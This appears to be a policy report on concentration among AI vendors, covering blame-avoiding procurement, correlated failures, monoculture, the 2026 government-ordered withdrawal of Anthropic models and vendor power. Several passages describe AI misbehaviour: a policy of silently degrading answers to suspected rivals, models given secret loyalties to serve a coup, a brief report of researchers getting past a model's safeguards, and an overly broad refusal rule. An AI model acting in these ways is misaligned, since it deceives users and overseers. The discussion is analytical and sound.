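Businesses use open models for only 19 percent of their tokens, even though these cost less than a fifth as much as closed models. One possible reason is that Chinese developers receive 89 percent of US businesses' spending on open models, and a US manager might find a Chinese model hard to explain to the board. The manager might also have sound legal or security concerns, or find that the cheaper model does the job less well.

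Open models' share of usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, so whatever is holding buyers back has become weaker. Some businesses choose open models partly to depend less on the leading labs. 观察者网 also describes how Cursor built its own product on a Chinese open model. A customer who would never sign a contract with a Chinese developer may happily buy from Cursor. This fits the earlier prediction that nervous buyers care more about the seller's name than the model behind it, but customers who judge Cursor only by its results would behave the same way.

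### A short list instead of a winner

Both sets of evidence make sense if nervous buyers regard Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as equally safe and pick whichever performs best that year. The leader could then change often while companies outside the group stayed small.

Menlo's figures fit this pattern. The three companies' combined share of API spending rose from 88 to 95 percent in a year, even though Google lost more than half of its share. If the three had split their combined share equally, the index would have been about 2,580 in 2025 and 3,010 in 2026. Growth in the combined share accounts for roughly 430 points of the 1,300-point rise. The other 870 or so came from Anthropic pulling ahead of the other two, which is hard to explain by blame avoidance if buyers regard all three as safe.

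The group's large share doesn't prove that fear of blame caused it either. Few companies can afford to develop the most capable models, so buyers who cared only about quality might choose the same few companies.

AI start-ups may have relied on the reputations of cloud companies until they had built their own. A manager who was nervous about Anthropic in its early days could get its models through Amazon's cloud, with Amazon's name on the contract. Wang and colleagues report that about 80 percent of large companies were comfortable using models hosted directly by the labs in January 2026, up from about 40 percent in March 2024.

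The list also seems open to newcomers with enough money and fame. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, grew from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of Ramp's customers in October 2026. A better test would be an obscure company with an equally good model. If buyers tried the model and still passed it over, quality would not explain their choice.

### Data that would settle the question

Market shares show which vendors buyers chose, but not what they thought of the ones they rejected. The most useful data would be the scores that organisations gave to competing AI products before they bought one. Researchers could then check how often buyers rejected the top-scoring product, and whether they did so more often when a board or an auditor was going to examine the purchase.

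Companies that sell procurement software may be able to help determine whether blame avoidance is the cause. One of them, Zip, has already released figures on how much its customers spend with AI providers, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software*. Spending figures alone wouldn't answer the question, but they might if combined with evaluation scores for the same purchases.

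Government surveys could reach more ordinary buyers. For *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone on topics including their reasons for adopting AI and the barriers they faced. A future wave of the survey could include a question about why businesses chose their AI supplier.

Asking buyers directly whether they chose a product to avoid blame would invite flattering answers, but researchers could ask indirectly. They could read half the businesses a list of four ordinary reasons, such as price and ease of use, and the other half the same list plus a fifth, that the choice would be easier to defend if it went wrong. Each buyer would say only how many reasons applied, so nobody would have to admit to the fifth. If the first group averaged 1.8 reasons and the second 2.1, about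 30 percent of buyers would have had blame in mind. To identify defensive decisions in the strict sense, researchers would have to add to the fifth reason that the buyer had thought another product was better.

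## What happens when many organisations depend on the same AI provider?

When many organisations depend on one AI provider, they can all run into trouble at the same time. The provider may have an outage, its model may make the same mistake everywhere, or a government may force it to withdraw a model. Sharing a provider can still make each organisation safer than it would be alone, because how often an organisation has problems is separate from whether others have them at the same time.

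### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of losing their AI system on any given day. On average, one hospital a day loses its system, whether or not they share a supplier. But if they all use the same supplier and lose their systems only when that supplier fails, all 100 lose them together on an average of one day in 100, with no losses on the other days.

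If each of 100 hospitals has its own supplier, and each supplier independently fails on 1 percent of days, at least one hospital fails on 63 percent of days. But ten or more fail on the same day only about once in 36,000 years, and the chance that all 100 fail on a given day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

A large provider may also be more reliable than a small one, so the table includes a shared supplier that fails half as often. The table's last column assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected, so ten failures on one day do 100 times as much harm as one.

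| Arrangement | Average failures per day | Chance that all 100 fail | Average harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate suppliers, each failing 1% of the time | 1 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 2 |
| Two suppliers with 50 hospitals each, failing 1% of the time | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 50.5 |
| One supplier, failing 1% of the time | 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| One supplier, failing 0.5% of the time | 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 50 |

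The more reliable shared supplier halves the average number of failures, but it makes a joint failure far more likely than separate suppliers would. Which effect matters more depends on how harm grows with the number of hospitals affected at once. If doctors can type their own notes for a day, each hospital's loss has little to do with its neighbours', and the shared supplier is the better choice. If hospitals cope with a failure by sending patients to one another, they have nowhere to send them when all of them fail. If harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected, the shared supplier could fail on no more than 0.02 percent of days to do as well as the separate ones.

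A hospital manager who moves to the more reliable supplier is being prudent, because the move halves the hospital's own risk, but the added risk of a joint failure falls mostly on other people. Careful buyers can therefore create this danger even when they aren't motivated by fear of blame. Buyers who are trying to avoid blame can do worse, because they may all pick a supplier that is no more reliable than the alternatives, which adds the risk of a joint failure without lowering average risk.

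### Outages

The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages were joint failures of this kind. An organisation can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, provided the two don't depend on the same thing. For example, if two developers' models run on the same cloud, both will be unavailable when that cloud goes down.

A backup that works for one customer may also fail if everyone needs it at once. If two AI providers each have half the market and run at 70 percent of their computing capacity, an outage at one leaves the other facing demand equal to 140 percent of its capacity. Some customers would then have no service, and the remaining provider's existing customers would get worse service too.

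### The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model, but three days later neither was available. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for approved organisations to use in finding and fixing security flaws.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to an Axios story quoted by 9to5Mac, Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or even to transfer them within the country. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable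 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic, which had a great deal at stake in the dispute, argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this revealed no special danger, because older and weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same flaws.

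On 26 June the government allowed Mythos to return to a first group of users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts this group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

Fable came back slightly different because Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless requests than before during routine coding. Blocked requests went to an older model. A company that had built software on Fable in June could therefore get different results in July from a product with the same name.

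Customers mostly complained and waited. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security and technology firms, some of which had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses before attackers could. Within two days, more than 100 executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google had signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders.

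Anthropic did lose some business because of the order. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times article, names the order as the main reason the company's revenue growth slowed in June, and adds that growth has since recovered. 赵's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, puts annualised revenue at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. By August, analysts and investors thought customers cared more about price and performance than about political risk.

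Fable had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and its users could go back to the models they had used the week before. The disruption would be much greater if a government withdrew a model that thousands of organisations had built into their work over a year, or all of a developer's models at once.

Even so, the episode showed that some common precautions give little protection. Customers who reached Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it along with everyone else, so spreading work over several hosts would not have helped. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so a second American developer was only a partial safeguard. Organisations outside the United States were in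 the weakest position, because the order was aimed at foreigners and the first organisations to get Mythos back were American.

### The same mistake everywhere

Organisations notice when a model they use becomes unavailable, but the model can repeat a mistake in hundreds of them for months before anyone notices. When many decision makers rely on the same algorithm or model, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can destroy.

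In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that firms can each gain by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm and still do worse as a group. Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from a large pool with one outstanding candidate. Each firm ranks the pool using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the person it ranked highest among those still available.

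The algorithm identifies the outstanding candidate 90 percent of the time, and each recruiter does so 80 percent of the time. Their mistakes are independent. A ranking that misses this candidate places them too low for either firm to reach.

| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Chance that neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 48% | 4% |
| One uses the algorithm, one a recruiter | 54% with the algorithm, 44% with the recruiter | 2% |
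| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 10% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival uses. If the rival uses a recruiter, the firm gets 54 percent with the algorithm instead of 48, and if the rival uses the algorithm, it gets 45 percent instead of 44. So both firms adopt the algorithm and get 45 percent each, when they could have had 48 percent each with recruiters. They do worse because the algorithm misses the same candidates for both firms, whereas with two recruiters, the second firm can pick up a candidate the first one missed.

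Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen with two firms, under some natural assumptions, and found it in simulations with more. Their model doesn't include fear of blame. Buying AI to avoid blame would make the problem worse if it led firms to share an algorithm that was no better than their recruiters. At 80 percent accuracy, the shared algorithm would leave the best candidate unhired a fifth of the time.

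### Would a second vendor's model catch the mistake?

Buying from two vendors helps prevent repeated mistakes only if their models make different mistakes. Suppose a bank has two models check every loan application, and each is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 0.25 percent of applications. If the second model is wrong in 40 percent of the cases where the first is, both are wrong on about 2 percent. The second model is still worth having, but there are eight times as many shared mistakes as the bank would expect if it assumed the errors were independent.

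Real models' errors do coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

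These comparisons predate the models businesses were buying in late 2026. The 60 percent figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model will fail where the first one did. To estimate that chance, a bank would have to test both models on its own loan applications. The more recent freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues also found no clear benefit from mixing developers.

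One likely cause is shared training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors caused by gaps in the data from errors caused by random choices during training. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual symptoms, and a dataset contains 1,000 people drawn at random. The chance that it contains nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If the group is missing, every model trained on the dataset may be wrong about everyone in it, and training more models on the same data won't help. Five times as much data would cut the chance of missing the group to under 1 percent.

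Errors that come from random choices in training are easier to deal with. Under certain conditions, the chance that every model fails the same person falls rapidly as more models are trained separately on the same data. Cohen and colleagues prove this for simple yes-or-no classification and don't measure commercial models. But developers train on much of the same public text, so a gap in that text could affect several vendors' models at once. A hospital worried about rare diseases may get more protection from testing one model on rare cases than from buying a second model.

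### Is monoculture less harmful than its critics suppose?

Two papers from 2026 defend monoculture, at least in part. One is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, by the philosopher Hedden and by Raghavan, who helped to start the debate. They consider the objection that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it rejects once will be rejected everywhere.

They reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one either way. Someone the first firm passes over may also be the next firm's top choice, because the higher-ranked candidates have already been hired.

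When two firms choose from three candidates, one candidate is always left out. If the firms share an algorithm that is equally likely to produce any ranking, a given candidate is left out in two of the six possible rankings, or one in three. The chance is the same if each firm has its own algorithm, because the candidate is then left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings.

A shared algorithm could still exclude a whole group, such as people of one race. Hedden and Raghavan find that this risk can be higher with one algorithm or with many, depending on how biased the available algorithms are assumed to be. If every algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, using only one is certain to exclude a group, while using a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, using only one never excludes a whole group, but an unlucky mixture can.

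They do accept the objection that several equally good algorithms bring more information to a market than one does, and are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate. A single algorithm that combined them all could in principle do at least as well, but they are unsure whether anyone could build one. In a market of competing AI vendors, building one would mean persuading rivals to pool their models.

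The other defence is that the damage is limited. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study a broader version of the hiring model. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They prove that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the group does at least half as well as it would under the best possible arrangement. In the hiring example the loss is far smaller. The best arrangement finds the outstanding candidate 98 percent of the time and selfish choices do so 90 percent of the time, a ratio of 1.09.

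The limit holds only if each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly, whatever the rest of the ranking looks like. If sources can break that condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. A shared model with a strong bias against some group, which is the case critics worry about, could break it. Even within the limit, losing up to half the possible value would be a disaster in many industries.

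Both defences are mainly about hiring, where places are scarce. Hedden and Raghavan assume a fixed number of jobs and leave the whole decision to algorithms. Lending can work differently, because a bank may approve everyone who looks safe enough. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10 percent of good borrowers. If five banks share the model, those borrowers can't get a loan from any of them. If the banks instead use five independent models with the same error rate, all five will reject only about one good borrower in 100,000.

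But bad borrowers get five chances too. If each model wrongly approves 10 percent of them, 41 percent will get a loan, compared with 10 percent under the shared model. So variety helps good borrowers at the lenders' expense.

With medical notes, nobody competes for a place. If a model tends to leave out a certain drug, it does so in every hospital that uses it, and no other hospital benefits. When hospitals share a model, the first to notice the fault can warn the others, and the vendor can fix it for everyone. But hospitals often find problems by comparing themselves with one another, which won't reveal a mistake they all make.

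### What financial authorities conclude

Financial authorities have studied shared AI providers more closely than most, because trouble at one bank spreads easily to others. The European Systemic Risk Board monitors dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the board's scientific committee, ranks the features of AI that could make such dangers worse. It puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first, concentration among a few providers second and the use of similar models third.

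They treat the last two as separate problems. Concentration creates single points of failure, whereas similar models can lead firms to take the same risks and react to events the same way. If one bank's model wrongly recommends selling a bond, other investors will probably buy it near the usual price. If every bank's model recommends selling, the price collapses, and the losses may force more sales. Harm then grows much faster than the number of firms that made the mistake, as it did in the last column of the hospital table.

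Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that a failure in AI that runs an energy grid or telephone network could stop payments and trading. A bank could therefore suffer from the failure of an AI provider it did not choose.

Research published by the European Central Bank on 18 November 2026 reached a similar conclusion. It found that firms can face shared risks even if they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a bank that uses a model to detect fraud and a fund that uses the same model to choose shares would both lose it on the same day if it became unavailable. The researchers asked for better data on how firms use AI and for stronger oversight of critical providers.

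The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is tying the financial system together more closely through common technologies and providers. It also identifies a second connection through the financing of AI, which it calls "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A bank that had lent to its own AI provider could lose both its money and its software if the provider collapsed. But the report found that the UK financial system had so far been resilient.

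These authorities broadly agree about how a joint failure could happen, but the requests for better data suggest that nobody can yet calculate with much confidence how likely one is.

### Too many to fail

Organisations might do more to avoid failing together if each expected to bear the full consequences. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too Many to Fail*, explain why banks may expect a rescue instead. When one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, so the government does not need to rescue it. When many fail at once, too few healthy buyers are left, and the government does better to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as each other. The government would like to discourage this by promising never to rescue any bank, but banks know it would break the promise in a crisis.

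Suppose, to simplify, that two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If they choose the same investments, they always fail together and the government rescues both. If they choose independent investments, both fail 1 percent of the time, and each bank has a 9 percent chance of surviving while its rival fails, in which case it can buy the rival cheaply.

Suppose a rescue is worth R to a bank's owners and buying a failed rival brings a profit of g. Matching the rival is then worth 0.10 × R, and being different is worth 0.01 × R + 0.09 × g, so matching is better whenever R is greater than g. A small bank can't easily buy a large one, so its profit from a rival's failure is low. This fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's finding that small banks have the stronger incentive to herd.

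A hospital manager choosing an AI vendor faces a similar calculation. Here R is the value of being excused because everyone else had the same problem, and g is the credit for keeping the hospital running while neighbouring hospitals have outages. A manager who gets little credit for a good outcome will prefer to choose the vendor that other hospitals use.

The reasons for leniency differ, however. A government may know that banks were reckless and still rescue them, because letting them all fail would do too much damage. In the models of managers' reputations, a board excuses a shared failure because it can't tell whether the manager chose badly. The board could learn more by asking how the manager made the choice, but a government that learned more about the banks would still face the same crisis.

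Customers of a failed AI provider might get both kinds of leniency. A regulator that would fine one bank for losing its payment system may hesitate to fine 50 for the same outage, and could support the provider instead. The June withdrawal offered slight evidence that being one of many customers helps, since a letter from more than 100 executives is harder to ignore than a letter from one. But Anthropic had also changed its safeguards by the time the government lifted the order, so the letter may have made no difference.

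## Who gains power when a few providers serve most organisations?

A provider that many organisations depend on can gain power over them even if its service never fails. It may be able to raise prices, turn customers away, change what its models will do, and learn a lot about its customers' businesses. But AI developers also depend on a few large customers and suppliers, and governments can pressure a few developers more easily than hundreds.

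### Power over prices

Customers will pay more than a rival charges if switching would cost them more than the difference. Suppose the switch itself to an equally good product would cost the hospital with the note-drafting software $150,000, and the hospital would use either product for three years. Its provider can charge up to $50,000 a year more than the rival before the hospital would save money by leaving.

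Fear of blame raises that limit. Suppose the manager personally feels 5 percent of the hospital's gains or losses, and fears the blame for a botched move as much as losing $1,000. The manager will then recommend the move only if it leaves the hospital at least $20,000 better off, so the provider can charge about $56,700 a year more than the rival.

Anthropic resists giving discounts to business customers that have used up the tokens they bought, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that the company does offer lower rates to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years and give up the right to cancel. These contracts save customers money at first, but make it harder to switch if a rival improves.

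Competition has pushed prices down, even though a few developers receive most of what businesses spend on models. Kharazian found in Ramp's October data that the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month. In *AI交易裂缝扩大*, 许 (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models by up to 80 percent in July, within three days of a Chinese developer releasing a powerful open model. An index of what customers actually pay Anthropic for tokens fell from more than $1.70 to $0.83 in the autumn.

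Average prices also fall when customers move to cheaper models, so these figures may exaggerate the cuts to any one product. Anthropic's index was still nearly twice OpenAI's, at $0.45. That could reflect power over prices, or just customers choosing more of its expensive models.

Customers can also use less AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40 percent said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent.

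### Power over access

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy the company at the time, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity through other hosts, and it promoted Google's models instead.

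A developer has less reason to refuse access to a hospital, which pays its bills and doesn't compete with it, than to start-ups and researchers who might become rivals. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of companies decide who may work with the most advanced models. Training such a model costs billions of dollars, so a university that loses access can't build its own. It can use open models, which limits the developers' power, but these may not be good enough for research on the most advanced systems.

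### Power over what models will do

A developer's rules apply to everyone who uses its model. Suppose a developer stops its model from discussing lethal doses of medicines. This might protect a suicidal teenager but prevent a hospital pharmacist from checking a prescription. The pharmacist can use another model if only one developer out of fifty adopts the rule, but may have no model that will answer if there are only three developers and all of them adopt it.

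Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make some answers worse when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. This objection seems too strong, since any company may try to stop rivals from copying its product. The secrecy is harder to defend, because customers who don't know they are getting worse answers have no reason to try another model, as they could after a refusal.

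The reversal shows that public criticism can limit this power, at least when people know about a policy. Large customers can also bargain over a developer's rules, though even the Pentagon could not persuade Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions.

### Power from information

Businesses send AI providers code, contracts and plans that they would show few other outsiders. Even a provider that never reads this material can see how much each customer uses its models. Anthropic, for example, supplies models to Cursor and also competes with it in coding tools. If Cursor's use of those models jumped suddenly, Anthropic could infer that its rival's product was selling well.

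Contracts limit what providers may do with this information. The main developers' standard business terms rule out training on customers' data by default, and some customers negotiate for immediate deletion. But a court order can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API output it would normally have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing it over copyright. The order exempted the customers with the strongest contracts, namely those on its Enterprise plan and API customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September.

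### Developers depend on others too

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. The figures below come from McEachran's (2026) summary of it in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

| Share of Anthropic's revenue | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales through cloud companies | 47% | 48% |
| Largest customers | two with 12% each | none above 10% |
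| Five largest customers together | not given | about 25% |

Anthropic now depends less on its two largest customers, but no less on the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their hold on it is unusually strong because they resell its models and also supply its computing power. Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Google, which sells competing models, can also make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

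Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, counting other suppliers, and must pay much of it regardless of how much its customers use. That is more than 14 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, although revenue was growing so fast that the comparison exaggerates the burden. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. By June, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic also plans its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and these could make it less dependent on cloud companies.

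A few founders and trustees will have more formal say over Anthropic's policies than the business partners it owes hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The company's seven co-founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board.

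Ramp's finding that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue on its platform also shows which customers have bargaining power. A business in that top 1 percent provides, on average, about 400 times as much revenue as a business outside it. The research firm YipitData gives a lower figure for Anthropic, estimating that its top 1 percent of customers provided 46 percent of its revenue in August, up from 25 percent a year earlier. On that estimate, a top customer provides about 84 times as much revenue as the average customer outside the top 1 percent.

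Anthropic's top customers could also leave or cut back together, since many are technology firms that rely on venture capital. The investment firm Coatue has put money into both Anthropic and Cursor, which spends some of its money on Claude. If investors lost confidence in AI, Anthropic could lose funding and customers at the same time.

Developers and their largest customers therefore depend on each other. A typical hospital has no such leverage. It might need its provider for every consultation, but the provider would lose little if the hospital left.

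### What governments gain

When a few firms provide most AI, a government can reach most users through those firms. For example, the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was about access by foreign nationals, but as a result every customer lost access to two models.

Concentration can make oversight easier. A regulator that can make 30 inspections a year could visit each of three providers ten times, but would need ten years to visit each of 300 once. Konwinski, who opposes concentration, accepts that centralising access can seem reasonable when powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

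Concentration can also make coercion easier. Suppose a government privately asks every provider to hand over customers' conversations, and each one independently has a 60 percent chance of agreeing. In a market with three providers, all of them would agree about 22 percent of the time. With 30 providers, all of them would agree less than once in four million times, so customers would almost certainly have an alternative. Concentration matters more for informal or secret pressure than for public laws, which can bind 30 firms as easily as three.

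Large firms can also afford to resist government pressure. Anthropic took the government to court over its exclusion from federal work, whereas a start-up with six months' cash might have given in. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could hurt its reputation however the case ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks.

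Large firms may gain influence over governments too. Suppose a new rule would cost the industry $300 million. If the industry consists of three equal firms, each has $100 million at stake and could sensibly spend $10 million on lobbying against the rule. If it consists of 300 equal firms, each has only $1 million at stake and would prefer to let others pay. A regulator may also rely on the large firms for expertise, or use their AI for its own work.

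### Could AI concentrate political power?

Some researchers fear that a very small group could use AI to take control of the most important political and economic decisions. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made this argument in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She described three ways it could happen, each of which could make the others easier.

One risk is a deliberate power grab. The head of an AI company might give its models secret loyalties, so that they serve that person while working inside government systems. A president might do the same with military AI, then cancel elections. In the past a coup needed thousands of people, any of whom could refuse to take part, but AI could do their work without the risk of refusal.

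Economic change could also take power from most people. Workers now have some leverage because employers need their labour and governments need their taxes. If AI did nearly all valuable work, a government could fund itself with revenue from AI companies and depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich autocracies do. A rich person could also pay for more copies of an AI system instead of recruiting and organising people.

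Hadshar's third concern is that people may lose the ability to understand what is happening. If events move too fast for anyone to follow without AI, journalists and judges may have to rely on AI systems to decide what deserves their attention. A bias in those systems could hide a power grab from the people best placed to stop it. A crude example came in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed almost immediately, but a subtler change could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

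One objection is that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful now, so they would unite to prevent it. Hadshar replies that they might not notice in time, might be busy with a war or mass unemployment, or might accept a share of the wealth. Elections could continue while a small group of oligarchs shaped the choice of candidates and made the important decisions. These are reasons resistance could fail, but they don't show that it probably would. Hadshar also said that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

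Defensive procurement would supply only part of what this argument needs.

| Step in the argument | What defensive procurement could add | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, judges and journalists rely on a few AI systems | Many of them choose the same familiar vendor | Events too fast or complex to follow without AI |
| Secretly loyal models work inside government | More agencies use the same developer's models | Someone able to create the loyalty and hide it |
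| A few organisations become far more capable than the rest | Some extra revenue for the leading developers | A large lead in capability and enough computing power to use it |
| Most people lose their economic leverage | Very little | AI that can do nearly all valuable work |

Defensive purchases probably add little revenue. The hospitals and councils most likely to buy defensively are mostly outside Ramp's top 1 percent. If half of the 20 percent of revenue that comes from outside that group were defensive, it would make up a tenth of the total. Ramp's data leave out many large corporations, so the true share could be higher. But a developer with a big enough lead in capability could gain power by using its best models itself, even without customers.

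Defensive buying matters more for secret loyalties and biased information, because both depend on how widely organisations use a system rather than how much they pay for it. A thousand small courts might add little to a developer's income but give its models influence over many judgments. Using several vendors could help reveal a bias, unless their models shared it.

Hadshar is sceptical of putting all advanced AI development into a single government project, and worries about international bodies that would also centralise it. She prefers an international body that would contract with several competing developers, on the model of Intelsat, which governments created to run communications satellites. This would keep the number of firms small enough to oversee while leaving more than one source of advanced AI.

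### When buyer and vendor blame each other

An AI provider can also gain power by avoiding responsibility. Suppose the hospital's software leaves a drug out of a patient's notes, a doctor approves them, and the patient is harmed. The vendor can say that its contract required a doctor to check every note. The hospital can say that it had no way to inspect the model, and that nobody can check 40 notes a day perfectly. Both arguments are plausible, so the patient may struggle to hold either responsible.

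In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that AI companies already shift responsibility onto individual users. Their examples include OpenAI's small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which leaves users to check its answers. They accept that some users have duties, such as a lawyer's duty not to submit invented cases to a court, but worry that blaming users distracts from how companies design their products. An organisation has more power than an individual to negotiate with a vendor or test its product, but the vendor can still argue that responsibility lies with the user.

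Shared blame can leave nobody with enough reason to fix a problem. Suppose a fault does $1.5 million of harm a year and would cost $1 million a year to prevent. If the vendor and the hospital each expect to pay for a third of the harm, or $500,000, and patients bear the rest, neither will pay for the fix, even though it costs less than the harm.

A vendor's size can help it shift blame to its customers. If one hospital out of 5,000 complains, the vendor can point to the other 4,999 and blame the way that hospital set up the software. But if hundreds of hospitals report the same fault, that explanation is no longer plausible, and a regulator can trace the problem to the vendor more easily than if the hospitals had all bought different products. This depends on hospitals sharing their complaints, and managers who fear blame have a reason not to.

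## What could weaken the pull towards dominant vendors, or limit the harm?

The available remedies act on different steps between blame avoidance and the harm from concentration. A hospital board can change how it treats managers whose purchases fail, but it has little influence over the market. A financial regulator can't tell a bank's board whom to blame, though it can push a large supplier to become more reliable. Several of the remedies could end up helping the dominant vendors.

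### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

A board that wants to judge managers by how they chose needs evidence from before anyone knew the result. Before signing a contract, a hospital manager could record which products the hospital tested, how each scored, what might go wrong and the reasons for the choice. If the purchase failed, reviewers could ask whether it was reasonable given what the manager knew. To avoid hindsight bias, the board could mix the record with those of four successful purchases and ask an outsider who doesn't know the outcomes to pick out the careless decision. If the outsider picked a different decision, the manager was probably unlucky.

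A record also makes a defensive purchase harder to hide if anyone who rejects the top-scoring product must explain why. In the first worked example, the manager was only 0.1 better off with the dominant vendor. If the embarrassment of explaining that choice to the board were even slightly greater than 0.1, the manager would pick the challenger.

Managers might respond by arranging the scores so that the famous vendor comes first, much as Chilean officials chose the procedure that auditors checked least. The hospital can make this harder by setting the scoring rules before the trial and asking doctors to rate notes without knowing which product generated them.

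Managers are also more likely to write honest records if honesty doesn't get them into trouble. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 315 managers in a large German public administration. The managers read workplace scenarios with options that served either the organisation or themselves, and rated on a four-point scale how likely they were to choose each one. The researchers looked at two conditions, which were psychological safety (the feeling that people can take risks and speak up without being punished) and authentic leadership (having a boss who is honest, fair and consistent).

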